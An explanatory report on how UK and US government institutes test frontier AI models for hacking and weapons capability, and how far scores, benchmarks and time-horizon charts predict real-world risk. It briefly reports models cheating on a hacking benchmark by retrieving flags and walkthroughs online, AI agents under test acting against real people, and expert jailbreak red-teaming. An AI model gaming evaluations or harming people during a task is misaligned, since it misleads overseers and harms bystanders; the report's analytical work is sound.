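# How far government tests of AI capability predict real-world risk

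## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what a result claims

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Most are large language models made by a handful of companies. Since late 2023, governments have run their own tests on these models to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Most of this work is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do or what its developer allows. The testers publish scores and trend charts, which ministers, companies and security agencies use to draw conclusions about danger. Those conclusions depend on several inferences from the scores, and each inference needs its own evidence.

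### The testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of results. Developers usually give AISI access through an API, which lets its staff send inputs to a model and receive outputs. They sometimes give access before public release, or supply a version with different safeguards from the public one.

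No law obliges companies to share their models with AISI, so its access depends on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). AISI itself paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in which AI agents under test acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

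The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It published most of its results under the earlier names.

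CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, agreeing to provide access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, on terms that allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* puts cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first among the risks the center is to evaluate, and includes assessments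 of rival countries' systems in its remit.

CAISI tests models on a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. That figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, which also reported that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications does include entries on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and on draft guidance from late November. But every model named in the list's 2026 entries is Chinese, which suggests that the public sees little of what CAISI finds in American ones. In August, the White House settled the details of voluntary hacking tests for leading US models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official did not immediately explain the metrics or how results would be reported.

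Ten other countries, France and Japan among them, have set up bodies similar to AISI, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) provides its findings to policymakers, AI companies, national security partners and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which specifically mentions companies' decisions about deployment. AISI does not issue rules, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. Its scores therefore influence decisions through how readers interpret them.

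### Six kinds of evaluation

The Trends Report lists six testing methods. Auto-graded task sets, in which software or another model marks the answers, are the easiest to repeat. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. For hacking, the task is usually a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must exploit a planted weakness to recover a hidden string of text.

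In long-form tasks, the model produces a substantial piece of work, such as a step-by-step laboratory protocol. AISI grades the protocols from 1 to 10, and a grade below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. In agent tasks, the model acts on its own in an open-ended environment. The standard example is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole multi-step attack.

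In expert red-teaming, human specialists attack the system. One might spend hours devising a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The time this takes indicates how strong the safeguards are, not how capable the model is. AISI found almost no correlation between the two, so a very capable model may have weak safeguards.

The remaining methods measure people. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model. For example, AISI had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet, and compared how often each group's protocols were feasible. A human-impact study examines how using a model affects the user, for instance through a randomized trial that measures emotional dependence on a chatbot.

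An uplift study resembles a misuse scenario more closely than a question set does, because it involves a person. It also costs more, takes longer, and uses less settled methods. CAISI published its draft practices, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only in November 2026, with comments open until the following February.

### What goes into a score

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To have it attack a network, evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, use other tools and work through many steps. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process and produce in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained exercises that each test a single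 skill, such as reverse engineering. AISI chose a low limit to keep results comparable from year to year, and it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what frontier models can do.

Raw scores mean little without a human baseline, the measured or estimated performance of human experts on the same tasks. The baseline can be a score or the time experts take to finish a task. Experts, mostly PhD holders, scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that is "60% better than experts" scores about 61%. For its narrow cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

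Most mistakes in interpreting a test result involve construct validity or external validity, two terms from the theory of testing. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a model saw the solution to a hacking exercise in training, its success may reflect memory more than skill. External validity is whether a result holds for tasks, people and settings outside the test. A model that is skilled at attacking small practice targets might still fail against a company with unfamiliar software and staff watching for intruders.

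### Four claims from one number

Suppose AISI reports that a model succeeds on half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. A reader may take the number to support any of these:

1. The model solved these tasks under these conditions.
2. It can solve similar tasks.
3. It can do the same in real settings.
4. Harm is therefore more likely.

Only the statement about these particular tasks is a record of something that happened. Moving from there to similar tasks is already an inference, and it has a price that one can calculate. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, works out a success rate for each task and averages the rates. For the error bar it takes the standard deviation *s* of the task rates and divides by the square root of the number of tasks *n*:

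SE = *s* / √*n*

Suppose a model averages 50% on a suite of 25 tasks, solving some nearly every time and others hardly ever, so that *s* is 40 percentage points. The formula then gives a standard error of 40/5, or 8 points. For a claim about those 25 tasks alone, the only uncertainty is chance variation across the ten attempts at each, and the standard error is about 2 points. The 8-point figure is the right one for a claim about similar tasks, but only if the 25 behave like a random draw from the wider set. If they were chosen because they were easy to build and grade, the standard error does not account for the resulting bias.

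According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes "benchmark accuracy," which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy," which is estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions. The two require different calculations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge."

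AISI draws these distinctions carefully in its post on the pace of cyber capability, which explains how to read one result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that, in its setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, "so long as they are similar" to the ones in AISI's narrow suite.

The claim applies to a particular setup and token budget. "Would succeed" indicates an estimate, which AISI derives from success rates across the whole suite rather than from a count of 16-minute tasks. The final clause extends the result to similar tasks without defining "similar". That omission matters because, by AISI's own account, the suite covers only some of the capabilities needed in a real cyberattack.

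The sentence contains nothing about real settings or harm. Elsewhere in the post, AISI states that its evidence does not show how well these capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems. But AISI also concludes from the pace of change that there is a growing potential for "tangible risks" that British organizations will have to deal with within months, and it urges them to invest in security now. That advice may well be right, but the time estimates alone are not enough to support it. AISI also cites other evidence, including attacks on simulated networks and defenders' reports that recent models have made them much better at finding vulnerabilities.

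Predicting how a model will perform in real settings from how it performs on similar tasks requires knowing what the test left out. The Trends Report mentions latency, cost and the difficulty of fitting a model into a working operation. Predicting harm also requires knowing things that no test of the model alone can measure, such as who has access to it, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

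These steps can also increase the danger. AISI warns that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, since it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on a chosen task), does not give them as much computation as they could use, and does not always build a scaffold for the purpose. An attacker with more patience or a better scaffold might get more out of the same model than AISI did.

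### How officials presented the results

AISI warns in the opening pages of the Trends Report that the document "should not be read as a forecast" and that the evaluations do not capture every factor that will shape the real-world impact of the capabilities they measure. AISI sometimes goes beyond those limits. It concludes from the gains in chemistry and biology that some of the barriers keeping risky research to trained specialists "are eroding," which is a claim about the world rather than about test performance.

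Ministers launched the report in a more confident tone. The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described it as offering hard numbers in place of speculation and the clearest data so far on what advanced systems "can actually do." The press release also included a disclaimer at least as strong as AISI's own, which said that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of present real-world risk. But the disclaimer is near the end, well below the headline findings, which are stated without some of their original conditions.

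The release's account of safeguards is an example of this. It reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to hours "between model generations," a roughly 40-fold improvement. The release did acknowledge that protection "still varies across companies," but it did not say that the 40-fold figure came from comparing just two systems, released six months apart, on one type of request. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas, and the Trends Report stresses that other systems and other kinds of request showed much less progress.

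The document's best-known number also lost qualifications in the press release. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% chance of success on its own test suite was doubling roughly every eight months, with eight months as an upper bound. The press release kept the eight-month figure and the word "some" before "cyber tasks," but dropped the success rate and the upper bound. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time, for 80% success, had fallen to 4.7 months.

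The factsheet that accompanied the release made the strongest claim, offering a clear and authoritative picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do." The tests can show that a model is able to do the tasks tested, but it is much harder to establish that a model cannot do something, because a model that fails with one scaffold and token budget may succeed with others.

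## How the test tasks are chosen

Because no test covers all of hacking, a testing body breaks the threat into skills, writes or borrows tasks that need those skills, and keeps the tasks it can grade automatically and run safely. Each step leaves out something that matters in a real attack, so a score depends partly on which tasks the body kept.

### From a threat to a task

Testers split a scenario such as "a criminal group uses a model to break into a company" into separate skills, because the whole scenario is too vague to score. These skills include finding a weakness in a program and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives one such breakdown in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*. Irregular leaves out some abilities that hacking shares with other work, although it notes that poor performance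 in them commonly holds models back. It also leaves out the use of human agents and purchases on the darknet, which it leaves to other kinds of test. These limits are sensible for a list of hacking skills, but an attacker may also need the omitted abilities, and lacking one of them can end an attack.

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that the institute began by commissioning its own capture-the-flag exercises and only later adapted public ones. Its staff thought they knew better than the organizers of hacking competitions which risks they wanted to model. The large advantage of public exercises is that hundreds of people may already have attempted them, and the first solver's time serves as a free human baseline. But players post their solutions online, and these may end up in models' training data.

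Grading is easy in either case, because a program only has to check whether the hidden string turned up. That matters to AISI, which often has little time with a model before release. But automatic grading excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgment. AISI had people grade the malware that models wrote, for instance, because that was still the fastest way to learn anything useful. The tests also mostly leave out tasks with human targets. Ghanem said the cyber team no longer ran many trials of phishing and fraud, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or money, because it thought the evidence for that risk was already good enough. So phishing is not missing from the scores because the testers consider it minor.

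Other omissions come from habit. Ghanem pointed out that capture-the-flag exercises nearly always run on Linux servers, while an evaluator interested in company networks needs Windows as well. They involve at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, so there is little to explore and few false trails. Competition organizers leave out long, careful reconnaissance because it is dull and nobody would play, but Ghanem suspected that many of the real bottlenecks lie there. The exercises also rarely include anyone monitoring the network, though whether a model can avoid getting caught was "probably the first thing" Ghanem would want to check. Testers could fix each of these problems within the format, but people who build new exercises tend to model them on existing ones.

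Testers cannot safely run a model against live targets such as a working hospital, so they use copies, which contain only the flaws, users and defenses that their builders put in. AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how well those tasks represent the threat.

These omissions affect the score in different directions. A test without defenders is easier than an attack on a well-guarded company, but leaving out phishing may force the model to break in by a harder route than a real attacker would choose. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

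### AISI's narrow cyber suite

AISI's main set of hacking exercises has 96 tasks. They cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography, among other skills. The last three are also standard in hacking competitions. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the make-up of this subset.

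| Level | Tasks | Who could typically solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst |
| Apprentice | 25 | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity |
| Practitioner | 19 | Someone with 3–10 years |
| Expert | 8 | Someone with more than 10 years |

The definitions of these labels vary somewhat. In its December 2025 Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, so "apprentice-level" results in different AISI publications may not be comparable.

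The number of tasks at each level also affects the average. The two lower levels account for 43 of the 70 tasks. A model that solved all of those and no others would score 61%, but it would score 50% if AISI weighted the four levels equally. The expert level has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the score for that level.

Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the percentage scores behind them, since all the models face the same mix of tasks. AISI has some evidence for this from matching two recent Chinese models with the earlier American models they most resembled. The 70 tasks gave the same matches as the full 96 did with a much larger token budget.

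### CAISI's cyber tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the two hacking tests that the American center now relies on most. One, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. A model's score is the percentage of challenges it completes. The test broadly covers puzzle-solving hacking and has the limits that Ghanem described.

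*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is narrower and deeper, with 41 flaws that all come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because billions of devices run it and its makers have hardened it heavily against attack. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the version of V8 then in use.

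The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch, the code change that fixed the flaw. It tries to get as far as it can through 16 levels, called "flags." The lowest two require only that the model's program reach the faulty code. The higher flags require it, in ascending order, to crash V8, gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox (the walled-off area meant to contain an attack), escape the sandbox, and run code of the attacker's choosing.

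The grader checks each step with a challenge that the model cannot fake. To test whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader places a random number there, runs the model's exploit and checks the answer against that number. For the top flag, the exploit must rename V8's main thread to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

CAISI reports the percentage of all flags that a model captures, which is easy to misread because it includes flags for reaching the faulty code. Doing that mostly requires reading the patch, and Lee and Brumley treat it as a baseline rather than a result. A model that only reached the faulty code, but did so for every flaw, would capture 2 of every 16 flags, or 12.5%. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 21.4% in CAISI's test, and more than half of that could have come from these flags.

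Lee and Brumley's results show that an average can hide large differences. All nine models they tested reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw. In the main test, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, got to the top, on 18 of the 41 flaws. The other eight models were public, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got to the top on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool.

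The test is built on one program, V8. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley works, says V8's defenses are typical of hard, high-value targets, which seems reasonable as a statement about difficulty. A high score is good evidence that a model can turn a known memory flaw into an attack on well-defended software. It doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw, because the patch shows where it is. It is also weak evidence about whether the model could attack, say, a badly configured file server, which takes different and perhaps easier skills. For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that such a server is safe from the model.

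Even within V8, the choice of flaws affects the scores. The public models did much better on errors in which V8 mistakes one type of WebAssembly data for another than on errors in its just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as the program runs. WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers run. The models would have scored higher on a test with a larger share of WebAssembly errors.

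*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. But Lee and Brumley point out that its main criterion of success is a crash, which is near the bottom of their ladder.

The choice between CAISI's two tests can change which model looks more dangerous. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3's overall hacking ability a wider margin of error than the other models' because the estimate relied on ExploitBench alone. A wider margin can account for having few tasks, but it cannot show how the model would perform at skills that none of those tasks require.

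### No list of attacks to sample from

A test suite's error bar covers similar tasks only if the suite behaves like a random sample of them. Nobody can draw such a sample for real cyberattacks, because nobody has a list of the tasks they involve. Many intrusions go unnoticed or unreported, attackers change their methods, and it is unclear what should count as one task. AISI's 96 exercises and CAISI's 285 challenges were chosen for good practical reasons rather than sampled at random, so adding more of the same would not make them more representative.

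Google DeepMind made the most systematic published attempt to start from real attacks instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They added databases of past incidents and advice from security experts, then picked types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They counted seven such types but listed only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (smuggling commands into a website's database) and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

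The researchers then divided each pattern into the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks, which runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from human attackers. They reasoned that little changes if a model makes an easy stage slightly easier, but if it removes the most demanding stage, attacks that were not worth attempting may become so. With outside partners, they wrote 50 new challenges aimed at these bottlenecks and avoided published material that a model might have seen.

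Through this exercise, Rodriguez and colleagues found that earlier evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked evasion, detection avoidance, obfuscation (disguising malicious code or activity) and persistence (keeping access after the break-in). They judged that AI could contribute significantly to all of these.

Their results also show how much the mix of tasks can change a score. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date, but the point still holds. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes evading detection, and 6.25% of those in vulnerability exploitation. Testers who used only exploitation tasks would have reported that the model could do almost nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the difference to task length, since the operational security tasks did not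 usually need a long series of flawless commands.

This set is closer to a sample of real attacks, but the Google data on misuse cover only how known state-linked groups used Gemini. They omit groups that Google had not identified and attackers who used other companies' models. Reducing 12,000 cases to 50 challenges also took considerable expert judgment, including guesses about where AI would help most. The grading filter applied here too. Phishing is on the list of attack patterns, but every challenge is a capture-the-flag task, and none of the 32 representative challenges the researchers list requires the model to deceive a person. The other 18 are variants of those 32.

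### Leaked answers and chosen benchmarks

Even a well-chosen task is useless if the model already has the answer. Testers call this contamination, and it can happen during the test itself. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that CAISI searched its test records for cheating. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. By CAISI's count, such solutions made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

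That is a small share, and testers can reduce it by cutting off internet access. Contamination in training is harder to deal with, because the record of the test may show no sign of it. The usual protection is a held-out benchmark, a test that its owner keeps private so that models cannot train on it.

Selective reporting can also mislead, even when every published number is accurate. A developer can run 30 benchmarks and publish only the 10 that make its model look best. Pre-commitment, or fixing the list of tests before seeing the results, protects against this.

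CAISI used both protections in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used a statistical model to combine results from many tests and estimated that V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select tests by their results.

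Two of the nine benchmarks in the main comparison were held out. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, a model receives a command-line tool in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where the gap opened up:

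| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 72% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software translation) | Held out | 60% | 44% |
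| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics and fell 16 or 17 points behind on the held-out tests. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to leave much room for a gap. Secrecy cannot explain the 14-point hacking gap, because CAISI now describes those challenges as public. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. The most suggestive comparison is between the two software tests, where DeepSeek trailed by 5 points on the public one and 16 on the private one. But those tests involve different tasks, repairing a program and translating one. CAISI's evidence shows that the developer's selection of tests gave too favorable a picture, but not how much of the difference came from leaked answers.

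Something similar happened with GLM-5.2. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 well behind even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, by 12 points compared with 19 on PortBench.

### Whether CAISI's own choices shape the answer

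CAISI also chose its tests. Committing in advance stops a tester from discarding inconvenient results, but not from choosing tasks that American models do well. CAISI's overall figure gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. More weight on mathematics would have narrowed DeepSeek's lag, and more on abstract reasoning would probably have widened it. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also has an interest in the results. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates."

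CAISI can answer part of this. Most of its benchmarks are public, so others can rerun them. It reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also published findings in DeepSeek's favor, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The better reply comes from a different institute, Britain's AISI, which used different tasks. On its narrow cyber tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a simulated company network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly,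 since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The two institutes agreed more closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, as did AISI on its narrow tasks, but in the simulated network AISI found it level only with the older Opus 4.5.

So tests that CAISI did not choose support the finding that DeepSeek's model was more than two months behind, at least for hacking. The eight-month figure does not have the same support. It describes the model's average position across CAISI's five fields, and AISI's results show that even within hacking the lag depends on the kind of task.

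Held-out tests make this sort of disagreement harder to settle because outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench. In its advice on preventing cheating, NIST suggests that evaluators can share data on a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. Critics could then examine what kind of work a test involves without giving future models the answers.

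## Charts of the length of task a model can complete

A score of 60% can mean very different things on two test suites, and every model from 2020 would have scored zero on a suite hard enough for this year's models. Charts of task length avoid these problems by measuring models in a unit most people understand, the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, estimated by fitting an exponential curve to past results.

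METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the method for software and research tasks, and AISI later applied it to hacking. A two-hour "time horizon" describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

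### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated times for the other 21. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. Each model tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

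Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. To summarize this, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to each model's results against the logarithm of human time. In its simplest form the curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*. The other two numbers, *h* and β, are the values that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

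Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate, which METR (2026) sets out in a March note on its modelling choices:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, a value picked for illustration. Then 4^(1/0.8) is about 5.7, and the 80% horizon is 120/5.7, or 21 minutes. The whole curve looks like this:

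| Expert time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which fits this example. A flatter curve widens the gap, and with a slope of 0.6 the factor is ten. METR's March figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are about that far apart, at roughly 12 hours for 50% and 70 minutes for 80%. Someone who quotes a horizon without its success rate could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

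The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, even one the data cannot support. In the example, it gives a 99% horizon of 23 seconds. In a January note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon is not measured separately, because every horizon comes from the same curve, which has two adjustable numbers.

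A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when that length is close to its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for hacking because an attacker can often try again, which would help with tasks that a model sometimes solves but not with those it never solves.

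### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date. With logarithms to base 2:

log₂(horizon) = *a* + *b* × release date

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time *d* is 1/*b*. Over *m* months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*).

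Kwa and colleagues calculated that, for models from 2019 to early 2025, 50% horizons doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) and 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. The choice of success rate greatly changes the height of the line but barely changes its slope, as one would expect if the ratio between the two horizons stays roughly constant from model to model.

For the same reason, the doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If the tasks in a suite are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon will be too low, but the slope of the line through them stays the same. Kwa's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

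### AISI's estimates for hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its narrow cyber suite and focuses on the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The difference compounds quickly. The last column below starts from the 16-minute horizon that AISI estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

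| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | 16 minutes becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 9.2 hours |

AISI moved from one row to the other after only three months of new evidence. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and two models from the same spring are too few to tell.

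In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the trend also depends on how much text AISI lets models process. The line for models from the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with the usual 2.5 million. AISI gave no new doubling time, but a line 60% steeper would shorten the 4.7-month estimate to about 2.9 months. The best models' 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one.

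AISI had posted no newer doubling time by late November 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that AISI's latest cyber result, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced on 1 December, came from a simulated network instead. The narrow suite had become too easy for the best models and could no longer measure their ability.

### What happens when models solve the longest tasks

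The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. This is saturation, in which models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them.

A horizon is the point where the success curve drops to 80%. If a model's results never drop that far within the range of tasks, the crossing point lies somewhere beyond the longest task, and its estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. The upper limit can then be almost anything. For example, if the slope is again 0.8 and a model attempts six unrelated 12-hour tasks, it would solve all six about 45% of the time with an 80% horizon of 24 hours, 87% with a horizon of 240 hours, and 98% with a horizon of 2,400 hours. A perfect result is unsurprising in all three cases, so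 it makes short horizons less likely but cannot show which horizon is right.

Having only six tasks of 8 to 12 hours also limits what AISI can conclude about tasks of that length. The six were not a random draw from all similar hacking tasks, but if they had been, and each was scored as solved or not, a model that fails 39% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance (0.61^6) of solving all six. So at 95% confidence, a perfect record on six tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Establishing 80% success from such tasks alone would require 14 without a failure. AISI can still produce an estimate because its curve also draws on shorter tasks.

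Running each task more times adds little information, because a model usually gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that in 83% of cases a model either solved a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt.

AISI's 2.5-million-token limit partly hides the saturation. AISI wrote in May that without the limit, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate." This casts doubt on the later 14-hour figure, which is longer than the longest task AISI described in May. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks to the suite, the figure comes from extending the curve past the data.

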